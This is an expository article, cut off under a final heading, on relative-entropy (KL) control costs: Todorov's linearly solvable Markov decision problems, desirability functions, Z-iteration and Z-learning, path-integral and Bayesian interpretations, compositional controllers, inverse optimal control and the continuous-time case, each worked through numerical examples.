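# KL divergence from default behaviour as a cost on optimisation: linearly solvable control and bounded agents

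## Decision problems, default behaviour and relative entropy

A relative-entropy cost penalises an agent for moving events, or its own behaviour, away from their default course. The size of the penalty is the relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system at the least cost. Emanuel Todorov showed in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) and *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) that this cost turns the central equation of optimal control, which is ordinarily hard to solve, into a linear one. The same expression appears in theories of decision-makers with limited capacity to think, in proposals for machines that optimise only mildly, and in the fine-tuning of language models, where it keeps the new model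 close to the old one. Whether it limits how hard an agent can optimise depends on exactly what it measures.

### States, costs and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision problem describes an agent that acts repeatedly in a partly random world. It consists of a set of world states x, a set of actions a available in each state, the probabilities p(x'|x,a) of moving to state x' after taking action a in state x, and a cost ℓ(x,a) incurred at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost.

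Todorov's 2009 paper adapts a textbook example of a machine that wears out. Its state is a whole number from 1 (in perfect order) to 100, and running it for one time step costs 0.02 times that number. Without repairs, the machine tends to get worse. The number stays the same or rises by up to eight with probability 0.9, and falls by one to nine with probability 0.1, with all changes within each range equally likely. The owner can choose one of ten repair levels, from 0 to 9, at a cost of 0.1 per level, and higher levels make improvement more likely. The problem runs for 50 steps.

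The owner has to think ahead because repair takes several steps to recover its cost. Away from the ends of the scale, a neglected machine worsens by an average of 3.1 points a step, and each level of repair reduces that by 0.8 points. A level of repair costs 0.1 and saves 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 in running costs at the next step. The 0.8 points carry forward into every later step, so repair pays only while at least seven running costs are still to come.

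Optimal control folds all such reckoning into one function, the cost-to-go v(x), which is the lowest expected total cost from state x onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(x) = min over a of { ℓ(x,a) + Σ p(x'|x,a) v(x') }

The sum runs over the possible next states x'. The lowest achievable cost from the current state is the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go from the next state, under the action that minimises this total. An agent that knows v therefore needs to look only one step ahead. The machine's owner faces up to 180 combinations of repair level and next state at every step, which gives roughly 10^113 possible histories over 50 steps, whereas a table of v for each state and time has 5,000 entries.

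The minimum makes the equation hard to solve. When the number of steps is fixed, one can fill in the table backwards from the last step, trying every action in every state. When the process instead runs until it reaches some goal, v appears on both sides of the equation, and the best action depends on the function one is trying to find. General methods guess v, work out the best actions, revise v, and repeat.

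### Relative entropy

Let p be a probability distribution over outcomes and u another one that the agent brings about in its place. The relative entropy of u from p is

KL(u||p) = Σ u(x) log( u(x) / p(x) )

or in words the average, under u, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere.

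If a fair coin is biased to land heads 90 percent of the time, heads becomes 1.8 times as likely as before and tails one-fifth as likely, so the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. In 2006 Todorov interpreted this divergence as an expected payment. Before each transition, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to the logarithm of the factor by which it has changed that state's probability. It then pays the price of the state that occurs. With the biased coin, it pays 0.588 for heads and collects 1.609 for tails, so its expected payment is 0.368.

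The order of the two distributions matters. In a control cost, the chosen behaviour comes first and the default second. If the default is the 90 percent coin and the new behaviour is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.511 nats. The average is over outcomes under the new behaviour, and a fair coin often lands tails, which the 90 percent coin seldom does.

At the extremes of this asymmetry, the divergence is finite in one direction and infinite in the other. Making a fair coin land heads every time gives a divergence of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. If the default is a two-headed coin and the new coin sometimes lands tails, the ratio u/p has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite, however rare the tails. Theodorou and Todorov, in *Relative Entropy and Free Energy Dualities* (2012), define the divergence as +∞ whenever the new distribution gives some chance to an event that the default rules out.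 Keeping the divergence finite therefore restricts an agent to outcomes that were already possible under the default. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, add that the default probability of these outcomes can be arbitrarily small. An agent can make an outcome with a default probability of one in a million certain, with a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

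### Whole histories

An agent acts over many steps, so one also needs the divergence between whole trajectories. Write u(x'|x) for the one-step probabilities under the agent's control and p(x'|x) for those under the default. From a starting state x0, the probability of the trajectory x1, x2, …, xT is a product of one-step probabilities, u(x1|x0) × u(x2|x1) × … in the controlled case and the same product with p in the default case. The logarithm of the ratio of two products is a sum of logarithms of one-step ratios. Average that sum over the trajectories that the agent produces, and the result is the chain rule:

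KL(u-trajectories || p-trajectories) = expected value, under u, of Σ KL( u(·|xt) || p(·|xt) )

The sum runs over the steps t, and the dot stands for all possible next states. Ten tosses of the biased coin have a total divergence of 3.68 nats. Penalising an agent at every step is therefore the same as penalising it once for the whole history. Theodorou and Todorov derive the corresponding result for continuous motion under random noise, where the divergence between trajectories is proportional to the expected squared control effort accumulated over time.

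The expectation is over the states the agent reaches. If a policy would depart sharply from the default in some state, that adds nothing to the sum when the agent never reaches the state, and a thousandth of the local divergence when the agent reaches it one time in a thousand. The sum also does not measure consequences. If the agent departs from the default once and default behaviour then produces the rest of the outcome, only that one departure adds to the sum.

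### Passive dynamics and reference policies

So far p has been any distribution chosen for comparison. In control problems it is the passive dynamics, the transition probabilities p(x'|x) that hold when the agent does nothing. The controlled dynamics u(x'|x) are the transition probabilities the agent brings about. For the machine, the passive dynamics are the wear at repair level 0. The top repair level reverses the odds, so that the machine improves with probability 0.9, and the divergence from doing nothing is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats. Each of the nine levels contributes equally, adding 0.195 nats, provided the machine is not near either end of the scale.

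Passive behaviour can include movement. Todorov usually takes a random walk as the default when the states are discrete, and a diffusion, its continuous counterpart, when they are continuous. Other settings have no natural description of the world without the agent, but they do have a usual way of acting, such as a driver's habits or the output of a language model before further training. A default rule for choosing actions is called a reference policy. One can penalise deviation from it with the same formula, replacing the probabilities of next states with the probabilities of actions.

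In both cases someone has to supply the default before it makes sense to ask how much an agent has changed, because the formula doesn't determine which default is right. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time represents 0.368 nats of control if it would otherwise have been fair, none if it was always biased that way, and 1.76 nats if it used to land tails 90 percent of the time.

### Why control needs a charge

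Todorov's problems start from an odd liberty. Where an ordinary agent picks from a list of actions, this one picks the transition probabilities u(x'|x) directly. Suppose it could do so for free. The only cost left is the state cost q(x), the cost of being in state x, which expresses what the agent is meant to achieve, and the Bellman equation shrinks to

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x'|x) v(x')

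An average is smallest when all its weight is on the smallest term. The agent therefore puts probability one on the state with the lowest cost-to-go and jumps there from any state. A machine at 97 would be in perfect order one step later and the jump would add no cost, so the control problem would be trivial.

The remedy is to add the divergence to the state cost, which gives ℓ = q(x) + KL(u(·|x)||p(·|x)). Jumps that the default excludes now have infinite cost, so the agent can no longer leap directly to a goal or make physically impossible transitions, which Todorov counts as a benefit. Jumps that the default only makes unlikely have a finite cost, which the agent has to weigh against the reduction in state cost. In Todorov's coin example, the default is a fair coin and the state cost is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin alone gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every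 time removes the state cost but adds a divergence of 0.693, which is worse. The best choice is a coin that lands heads 27 percent of the time, for a total cost of 0.38. With the divergence included, the minimisation has an explicit solution in every state, and the Bellman equation becomes linear in exp(−v(x)).

### A price or a budget

Adding the divergence to the state cost without a weight makes each nat cost one unit. More generally, the agent minimises the expected state cost plus λ times the divergence, where λ is the cost per nat. For the machine's owner, λ is in effect about 0.51, since a level of repair costs 0.1 and moves the odds by 0.195 nats. A high λ keeps the agent near its default. As λ falls towards zero, the agent does whatever is best among the moves possible under the default. Todorov showed in 2006 that on a graph with a fixed cost per step, this means taking the shortest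 path to the goal.

Under a KL budget, the agent instead minimises the state cost subject to a cap on total divergence, with no penalty for divergence below the cap. For a single fixed problem the distinction hardly matters, because any binding budget gives the same behaviour as some penalty per nat. For example, the coin with 27 percent heads is the best choice both with a penalty of 1 per nat and under a budget of 0.111 nats.

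A fixed penalty per nat and a fixed budget of nats have different effects when the stakes change. If the cost of heads rises from 1 to 10, an agent with a penalty of 1 per nat makes heads a one-in-22,000 event and uses 0.6926 nats, almost all of the 0.693 possible with a fair coin. Under the budget of 0.111 nats, the coin stays at 27 percent heads however high the cost of heads. A penalty therefore sets no fixed limit on departure from the default, except by ruling out what the default makes impossible. Todorov proves that the relative entropy of a single step can never exceed the logarithm of one over the smallest non-zero default probability. For the machine in the middle of its scale, this maximum is ln 90, or 4.5 nats, and large enough stakes will outweigh a penalty of that size. A budget does set a fixed limit, but the limit stays the same even when a great deal is at stake for good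 reasons. The control papers use a penalty, but the claim that relative entropy bounds optimisation is easier to understand as a claim about budgets.

### Origins

The mathematics is older than the KL formulation and began in continuous time. Fleming and Mitter (1982), in *Optimal control and nonlinear filtering for nondegenerate diffusion processes*, connected the estimation of a noisy system's hidden state with a control problem whose Bellman equation becomes linear under a logarithmic change of variable. Dvijotham and Todorov call this the first application of that transformation to control. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), instead credits a 1978 paper by Fleming, and traces the transformation to Schrödinger. Kappen extended the result to a wide class of noisy systems with a quadratic control cost, and showed that one can estimate the solution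 by simulating random paths. Todorov, working independently, asked whether anything similar held for arbitrary dynamics. His answer was the discrete-time problems of 2006, which use relative entropy as the control cost, and the 2009 paper showed that the continuous problems are a special case of them. The field is still called both "KL control" and "path integral control", as *Deterministic particle flows for constraining stochastic nonlinear systems* (2021) notes, and *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) still uses the same logarithmic transformation.

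## How the relative-entropy cost makes optimal control linear

Once the agent pays for relative entropy, its Bellman equation becomes

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { KL(u(·|x)||p(·|x)) + Σ u(x'|x) v(x') }

where u can be any distribution over the next states that p allows. Todorov calls a problem of this form a linearly solvable Markov decision problem. The equation still contains a minimum, but one can now carry out the minimisation on paper, once and for all states.

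### Removing the minimum

Todorov gives every step in the supplement to the 2009 paper. Both terms inside the braces are averages under u, so they combine into one:

Σ u(x'|x) [ log( u(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ) + v(x') ]

Because the control cost is itself a logarithm, v(x') can join it in the form log(1/exp(−v(x'))). Todorov names the quantity exp(−v(x)) the desirability, z(x). It equals 1 where the agent has nothing left to pay, and each further unit of expected cost divides it by e, about 2.72. The sum is now

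Σ u(x'|x) log( u(x'|x) / ( p(x'|x) z(x') ) )

This resembles the relative entropy of u from the product p × z. The product is not a probability distribution, however, because its values do not sum to one. They sum to

G[z](x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

which is the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing the product by G[z](x) turns it into a proper distribution, and correcting for the division leaves one extra term:

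Σ u log( u / (p z) ) = KL( u(·|x) || p(·|x) z(·) / G[z](x) ) − log G[z](x)

Only the first term on the right depends on u, and it falls to its minimum of zero when the two distributions agree. The best choice is therefore

u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G[z](x)

The minimum is then −log G[z](x), and the Bellman equation shrinks to v(x) = q(x) − log G[z](x). Changing the sign and taking exponentials gives

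z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z](x)

The equation is now linear because each unknown z(x) is a weighted sum of other unknowns, with weights fixed in advance by the state costs and the passive dynamics. At a goal state, where the process stops, z(x) is exp(−q(x)).

The optimal transition probabilities u* are the default probabilities, each multiplied by z(x'), the exponential of minus the next state's cost-to-go, and rescaled to sum to one. Every optimum under a relative-entropy penalty has this form, which is called exponential tilting. If one next state has a cost-to-go one unit lower than another, tilting multiplies the default odds in its favour by e. The multiplier z(x') does not depend on the agent's current state. Todorov observed in 2006 that the optimal controller therefore favours good states but leaves the details of how to reach them to the passive dynamics.

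The same algebra shows that if an agent chooses a distribution u other than u* in state x and acts optimally afterwards, its cost exceeds v(x) by exactly KL(u||u*).

These formulas reproduce the figures for Todorov's coin, which is a one-step problem. The desirabilities of heads and tails are exp(−1) = 0.368 and 1, and their average under a fair coin is G = 0.684. The optimal chance of heads is therefore 0.5 × 0.368 / 0.684 = 0.27, and the total cost is −ln 0.684 = 0.380. Leaving the coin fair raises the total cost by 0.120, which is the relative entropy of a fair coin from the optimal one.

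### The price of control

With a price λ on each nat, the agent minimises q(x) + λ KL(u||p) plus the expected cost-to-go. Dividing the whole equation by λ gives back the original problem with q/λ in place of q and v/λ in place of v. Jonsson and Gómez (2016), in *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems (Extended Version with Supplementary Material)*, carry the price through the derivation, using rewards where Todorov uses costs. In terms of costs, the desirability becomes z(x) = exp(−v(x)/λ), and the linear equation becomes

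z(x) = exp(−q(x)/λ) G[z](x)

The future then contributes −λ log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')/λ) to the agent's cost. Dvijotham and Todorov describe this kind of expression as a soft minimum. When λ is very large, it approaches the plain average of v under the passive dynamics, and when λ approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary minimum over the next states that p allows. A large λ therefore keeps the agent near its default, while a very small one lets it pick the best available state, or divide its probability among several that tie. In the coin example, the optimal chance of heads rises to 47.5 percent when λ is 10.

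### A chain with two states

A small problem with several steps shows the linear equation at work. An agent starts in state A. From A the passive dynamics lead to A again or to B, with probability 1/2 each. From B they lead back to A or on to the goal G, again with probability 1/2 each. Every step spent outside the goal costs 1, and the price of control is 1. Since z(G) = 1, the equations are

z(A) = 0.368 × ( ½ z(A) + ½ z(B) )

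z(B) = 0.368 × ( ½ z(A) + ½ )

The first equation gives z(A) = 0.225 z(B). Substituting this into the second gives z(B) = 0.192, and therefore z(A) = 0.043. The costs-to-go are minus the logarithms of these numbers, 1.65 from B and 3.14 from A.

The optimal transition probabilities are the passive ones weighted by the desirability of the next state and normalised. From B, the goal has desirability 1 and A has 0.043, so the agent moves to the goal with probability 1/1.043 = 0.96. From A, it moves to B with probability 0.192/(0.192 + 0.043) = 0.82. Control is stronger at B because falling back to A instead of reaching the goal adds more cost than staying at A instead of moving to B. Starting from A, the agent takes 2.32 steps on average, against 6 under the passive dynamics. These steps contribute 2.32 to its expected cost, and control contributes the other 0.82.

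The price moves the solution between doing nothing and taking the shortest path:

| Price λ | Chance of A to B | Chance of B to G | Cost-to-go from A | Cost-to-go from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 1.00000 | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 3.14 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 5.16 | 3.25 |
| very large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |

With many states, one can use a standard linear solver or repeated substitution, which Todorov calls Z-iteration. Z-iteration starts with z = 1 everywhere, computes the right-hand side of the linear equation, uses the result as the new z, and repeats until the values settle. On the chain, seven rounds give both desirabilities correct to three decimals. Todorov proved in 2006 that the method always converges for problems with a goal, and that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor each round. Convergence is faster when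 state costs are high or when the passive dynamics tend to end the process soon. In Todorov's simulations on randomly generated problems, the number of rounds did not grow systematically with the number of states.

### Tests of speed

Todorov first tested the method on shortest paths. The passive dynamics are a random walk on a graph, and every step outside the destination has a large cost ρ. Dividing the cost-to-go by ρ gives the length of the shortest path plus an error, which is the total control cost divided by ρ. If that error is below 1, rounding down recovers the exact length. The test graph was a 2003 map of 190,914 internet routers and their 609,066 connections, and path lengths to the chosen destination ran from 1 to 15. With ρ = 40, the method found every length exactly, about five times faster than a dynamic-programming algorithm that Todorov had adapted to the problem and optimised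 to the same degree.

Setting ρ too high can make desirabilities too small to compute. A path of 15 steps has a desirability of at most exp(−600), or about 10^−261, at ρ = 40. At ρ = 50 this bound falls to about 10^−326, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Todorov ran 500 further problems, with one to five random destinations each, at each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70, and found a comfortable range in which neither kind of error occurred. He left a thorough comparison with dedicated shortest-path algorithms for later, though he suspected the dedicated algorithms would be less efficient. For graphs like this one, whose edges all have the same length, the usual dedicated algorithm is breadth-first search. Its running time also grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, so the fivefold gain doesn't establish that the linear method is the fastest available.

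The second test is a standard control problem in which a car has to park on a hillside, arriving near a given position at almost zero speed. The driver controls acceleration, and gravity and random disturbances also act on the car. The cost combines time with the square of the acceleration. Todorov divided position and velocity into a grid of 101 by 101 states and solved the problem with Z-iteration and two general methods, value iteration and policy iteration. Value iteration repeatedly recomputes the Bellman equation, including its minimum. Policy iteration alternates between computing the cost-to-go of a fixed policy and improving that policy. All three methods produced controllers that performed identically, but Z-iteration needed only about a tenth as many updates as policy iteration and a hundredth as many as value iteration.

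The comparison was fairly generous to the general methods, because Todorov tuned policy iteration by hand and did not count the time that it and value iteration spent searching through 101 possible accelerations. When policy iteration solved its linear equations directly, it converged in ten rounds, while the linearly solvable problem needs the equivalent of only one such solution. This advantage follows from the structure of the equation, but it applies only to problems that belong to the class or can be approximated within it.

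### Tasks without an end, and discounting

Some tasks have no goal at which to stop, and the agent minimises its average cost per step, c. The total cost is then infinite, so v measures only how much better or worse it is to start in one state than in another. The same derivation gives

exp(−c) z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z](x)

This is an eigenvalue problem. The right-hand side multiplies the list of desirabilities by a fixed matrix, and the solution is the list that this matrix only rescales. The largest rescaling factor, or eigenvalue, is exp(−c), so solving for z also gives the average cost c. If the owner of Todorov's coin tosses it forever, the matrix has the row (0.184, 0.184) for heads and (0.5, 0.5) for tails. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.684, so the cost per toss is −ln 0.684 = 0.380, as found earlier.

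Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, shows that the same matrix gives the share of time the optimally controlled system spends in each state. The share for state x is proportional to z(x) times the corresponding entry of the transposed matrix's leading eigenvector. For the coin, all entries of that eigenvector are equal, so the shares of heads and tails are proportional to 0.368 and 1, which again gives 27 percent heads.

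Discounting, the usual practice in reinforcement learning of multiplying each later cost by a further factor α below 1, breaks the pattern. The Bellman equation then contains αv(x') in place of v(x'). Since exp(−αv) = z^α, the result is

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z^α](x)

and the unknown appears to the power 1 on one side and α on the other. The optimal action still has an explicit form, proportional to p × z^α, but the equation for z is no longer linear. Todorov found in 2006 that repeated substitution still converges rapidly in practice.

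Giving the passive dynamics a probability 1 − α of ending the process at every step produces a linear problem that resembles discounting. In an ordinary decision problem the two are equivalent, because the agent has no influence over the ending. They differ here because the agent chooses the transition probabilities, so it can make the ending more or less likely by incurring a relative-entropy cost.

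### Averages over passive histories

The linear equation expresses z(x) through the desirability of the next state. One can replace that desirability with the same expression for the state after it, and continue until the process reaches a goal. The result is the path-integral formula:

z(x) = average, over passive histories starting at x, of exp( −total state cost )

The formula contains no control cost because it averages over histories in which the agent does nothing. The lowest cost achievable with control can therefore be calculated from the uncontrolled system. From B in the two-state chain, the direct history to the goal has probability 1/2 and cost 1, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184. The detour B, A, B, G has probability 1/8 and cost 3, so it contributes 0.006. All longer histories together add less than 0.002, bringing the total to 0.192. The formula gives a cost-to-go of 1.65,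 compared with an average cost of 4 for passive histories from B, because the exponential gives most of the weight to low-cost histories.

If the state costs are never negative, we can imagine that a passive process dies at each state with probability 1 − exp(−q(x)), which is 63 percent at every state outside the goal in the chain. Then z(x) is the probability that a process starting at x reaches the goal alive, and the optimal behaviour u* is the behaviour of the passive processes that survive. Of those that start at B and survive, 96 percent go directly to the goal, which is the optimal probability found above.

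The formula also suggests a way of learning z without knowing the passive dynamics or the state costs in advance. One can watch many passive histories and average exp(−total cost), but the average settles slowly when cheap histories are rare. Todorov proposed a faster method, Z-learning, which updates its estimate after every observed transition from x to x':

z(x) ← (1 − η) z(x) + η exp(−q(x)) z(x')

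Here η is a learning rate that decreases over time. At B in the chain, a passive transition to the goal moves the estimate towards 0.368, and one to A moves it towards 0.016. The two transitions are equally frequent, so the estimate settles at the average, 0.192. The method therefore finds the optimal cost-to-go from passive behaviour alone.

The 2009 paper compares Z-learning with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a value for every state-action pair. Todorov used a grid with obstacles and at most nine possible next states from each cell. For Q-learning, he built an ordinary problem with the same optimal cost-to-go. In each cell, one action reproduced the optimal transition probabilities, and the others aimed the same distribution at different neighbours. He tuned both algorithms' learning rates by hand and repeated each simulation ten times. Z-learning reduced its error faster,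 mainly because it had to estimate only one number per cell, while Q-learning had to estimate up to nine. In the 2006 paper, the two algorithms converged equally fast on the smaller of two grids.

Learning from passive observation is slow because, as Jonsson and Gómez point out, it usually amounts to following a random walk. In Todorov's simulations, learning was faster when the learner acted on its current estimate of u* and corrected each update by the ratio of passive to actual transition probabilities. That correction requires knowing p, so the faster version loses one advantage of the passive method, which can learn without a model of the passive dynamics.

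### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Multiplying the optimal transition probabilities along a trajectory gives the probability of the whole trajectory. The desirabilities of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

u*(trajectory) = p(trajectory) × exp( −total state cost ) / z(x0)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis and then rescales. The passive dynamics supply the prior, exp(−q(x)) acts as the likelihood of an observation made in state x, and z(x0) is the rescaling constant. The controlled system's behaviour therefore has the same distribution as the passive system's behaviour conditioned on evidence that favours low-cost states. According to Dvijotham and Todorov, the minimisation at the centre of the derivation had already been used to characterise Bayesian posteriors.

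Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, reach the same result without a Bellman equation. They show that the expected total cost of any controlled behaviour is its relative entropy from the product of the passive trajectory distribution and exp(−total state cost). Normalising this product turns the cost into a proper divergence plus a constant, which is minimised when the controlled trajectory distribution equals the normalised product, the posterior. Control then becomes a statistical inference problem, so existing algorithms for exact and approximate inference apply to it.

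They demonstrated this with a puzzle in which blocks stand in stacks around a ring, and each move shifts one block to a neighbouring position. When the task was to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions, the method gave equal probability to starting left and starting right. Larger versions soon became hard to compute, and an exact calculation for four blocks, six positions and eleven time steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a fast approximate method, worked for four positions but failed to converge for larger rings. A slower approximation found a correct plan in every run. Linearity removes the search over actions, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of moving parts.

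In the linear-Gaussian problems where Rudolf Kalman discovered the duality between control and estimation, every control problem has an estimation counterpart. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, Todorov finds that beyond this setting control problems are the larger class, and only some of them have an estimation counterpart.

The trajectory formula can be used to find the most likely trajectory of the controlled system before knowing the optimal controller. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, where each step contributes its state cost plus −log p(x'|x). The most likely trajectory has the smallest sum, and methods for deterministic problems can find it.

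### Mixing solved problems

Adding solutions of a linear equation gives another solution. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, uses this to build optimal controllers from existing ones. The component problems must share their passive dynamics, their state costs and the places where they can end. They may differ in the final cost f_k(x) of ending at x. If a new problem has a final cost f that satisfies

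exp(−f(x)) = Σ w_k exp(−f_k(x))

for some weights w_k, its desirability is z(x) = Σ w_k z_k(x) everywhere. The new optimal controller is a mixture of the old ones, in which controller k has a share of w_k z_k(x) / Σ w_j z_j(x). The shares change from state to state, and the controller best placed to finish its own task from x has the most influence there.

For example, in a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end, suppose the passive dynamics move left or right with equal probability and each step costs 1. If only the left exit is open, the desirabilities of the cells from left to right are 0.191, 0.036 and 0.007. If only the right exit is open, they are reversed. With both exits open, each cell's desirability is the sum of its values in the two single-exit problems, so the new values are 0.197, 0.073 and 0.197 after rounding, and the problem doesn't have to be solved again. The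 optimal controller is then a weighted mixture of the two single-exit controllers. In the leftmost cell, the controller for the left exit has a weight of 97 percent. In the middle cell the weights are equal, so an agent starting there is equally likely to step left or right.

The rule covers tasks of the form "reach this target or that one", because a sum of desirabilities is large wherever any component is. It does not in general cover tasks that combine requirements by adding their costs, because adding costs multiplies their exponentials. Todorov applied the rule to a preliminary model of human arm movement with about 20 million states, which took less than two minutes of processor time to solve. A mixture of controllers for two distant targets moved the hand to one or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand during the movement.

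In a second test, on a disk with 24,520 interior states, Todorov used mixtures of 40 or 70 building blocks to approximate solutions to a large family of problems in which the agent had to leave the disk at a given point. The approximate desirabilities were accurate over most of the disk, but near the edge they were sometimes negative, and a negative desirability has no corresponding cost-to-go.

### Why several routes are better than one

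Opening the second exit lowers the cost-to-go of the middle cell by ln 2 (about 0.69), from 3.32 to 2.62, although the nearest exit is no closer than before. Either first step from the middle now leads towards an exit, so the agent no longer incurs a control cost for steering that step.

Todorov illustrates the same effect with a small graph in which every step costs 1. At one state, every path is equally good, so the optimal action is the passive one and the cost-to-go is the length of the shortest path. At another state, only one direction is good, and forcing the move in that direction adds a control cost of 0.6. In general, if m of k equally likely moves lead to equally good states and the rest must be avoided, selecting a good move has a control cost of log(k/m). With eight possible moves, this is 2.08 nats if one is good and 0.69 nats if four are.

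Todorov calls this a preference for error tolerance. An agent with this cost may take a somewhat longer route if chance is less likely to ruin it, though the preference is weaker when the control cost is low. However, what counts as several routes depends on the default. If someone divides a corridor into two parallel ones and each is a separate move in the random walk, the cost of getting through falls even though the destination is unchanged.

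### Inferring goals from behaviour

Because u* depends on z in a simple way, an observer who knows the passive dynamics can also infer an agent's costs from its behaviour. Suppose that in the two-state chain the agent moves from B to the goal 95.9 percent of the time and back to A 4.1 percent of the time. The passive odds were even, so the desirability of the goal must be about 23 times that of A. Since z(G) = 1, the cost-to-go from A is ln 23, or 3.14. The agent's moves from A give the ratio of z(B) to z(A) in the same way, which puts the cost-to-go from B at 1.65. Rearranging the linear equation gives q(x) = v(x) + log G[z](x), and so a state cost of 1 in both A and B.

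Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, turn this into a general method. They look for the costs-to-go, v, that make the observed transitions most probable. The negative logarithm of that probability is a convex function of v, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. Most earlier methods involved guessing a cost function, solving the control problem for it, comparing the result with the data and repeating. In ordinary decision problems, many cost functions can also explain the same optimal behaviour.

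Dvijotham and Todorov compared their method with three earlier ones on grids with obstacles. They took the data from an ordinary decision problem, which they converted approximately into a linearly solvable one, and gave every method the exact frequencies of optimal behaviour instead of a finite sample. Their method was the fastest at every grid size. Two of the earlier methods recovered the optimal policy exactly, while the policy inferred by the new method had a cost 6 percent above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3 percent above it on one of size 40. They also showed that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known method for inferring goals, solves the special case in which the passive dynamics are uniform. In this comparison, it gave the same answers as their method but took about 20 times as long.

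The inferred costs are only as accurate as the assumed default. If the agent in the chain would move from A to B 82 percent of the time by default, then moving that often reveals no preference between the two. The data also don't reveal λ, the weight on the control cost. Doubling both λ and all the state costs leaves behaviour unchanged, so costs can be recovered only as multiples of λ. Finally, the method can't infer costs for states that the observed agent never enters. When Todorov inferred the costs-to-go of the parking car from 20 transitions out of each state, the map had gaps wherever no transition had landed.

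## Continuous motion, noise and ordinary actions

A motor or a muscle cannot set the probability of every next state, as the agent in a linearly solvable problem does. It applies a force, which shifts the whole range of likely outcomes without changing their spread. Todorov describes such systems by the equation

dx = a(x) dt + B(x)( u dt + σ dω )

The change dx in the state over a short time dt has three sources. The drift a(x) is how the state moves without control or noise, u is the control signal, and σ dω is random noise of amplitude σ. Here ω is Brownian motion, the running total of many small independent shocks. The factor B(x) turns both control and noise into changes of state. For a moving mass, the state is its position and velocity, and control and noise are both forces that change the velocity. Setting u to zero gives the passive dynamics.

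### From relative entropy to effort

After a short step of length h, the passive system has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean x + h a(x) and, in one dimension, variance hσ²B². Control moves the mean by hBu and leaves the variance alone. The relative entropy between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so

KL = (hBu)² / (2hσ²B²) = h u² / (2σ²)

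B cancels because it scales the control and the noise equally. With several control signals, u² becomes the sum of their squares, |u|². Over a whole history, the control cost is the integral of |u|²/(2σ²), the quadratic effort cost that control engineers already commonly use.

In *From information theoretic dualities to Path Integral and Kullback Leibler control*, Theodorou, Dvijotham and Todorov derive the cost of a whole trajectory from Girsanov's theorem, which gives the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under two diffusions with the same noise but different drift. Any change in drift has a cost per unit time of half its square divided by the noise variance. The result also covers controls that change the drift nonlinearly.

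### Cancelling the nonlinear term

In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. For one state variable and a task that ends at a goal, it is

0 = min over u of { q + u²/(2σ²) + (a + Bu) v′ + ½σ²B² v″ }

Here q is the state cost per unit time, and v′ and v″ are the slope and curvature of the cost-to-go. The expression in braces is quadratic in u and reaches its minimum at u* = −σ²B v′. The best control therefore pushes towards lower cost-to-go, and pushes harder where the slope is steeper. Substituting it gives

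0 = q + a v′ − ½σ²B² (v′)² + ½σ²B² v″

The squared slope makes this equation nonlinear. Now let v = −log z, so that v′ = −z′/z and v″ = −z″/z + (z′/z)². The control term contributes −½σ²B²(z′/z)² and the noise term contributes the same amount with a plus sign. The two cancel, and multiplying the rest by z leaves

q z = a z′ + ½σ²B² z″

which is linear in z.

The cancellation requires the coefficient from control to equal the coefficient from noise. For a system in which noise enters through a matrix C and the control cost is ½uᵀRu, Todorov gives the general condition as CCᵀ = BR⁻¹Bᵀ. The left side describes how strongly noise disturbs the state in each direction, and the right side describes how far control can move it in that direction for a given control cost.

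Noise and control must be able to cause the same changes, and the penalty on control must be low where noise is strong. A mass pushed by a motor and by random forces satisfies the first requirement. If noise also acted directly on its position, a nonlinear term would remain, because no force can change position without first changing velocity. The opposite mismatch is worse, because the relative entropy would be infinite if control could move the state in a direction that noise never does.

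Dvijotham and Todorov find that the freedom to reshape the distribution does not change the optimal control law in the continuous-time limit. The optimum in the discrete problem multiplies the passive distribution by exp(−v). Over a tiny step v is nearly linear, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its variance. The shift is −hσ²B² v′, which is the same shift that u* produces.

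### Less noise, dearer control

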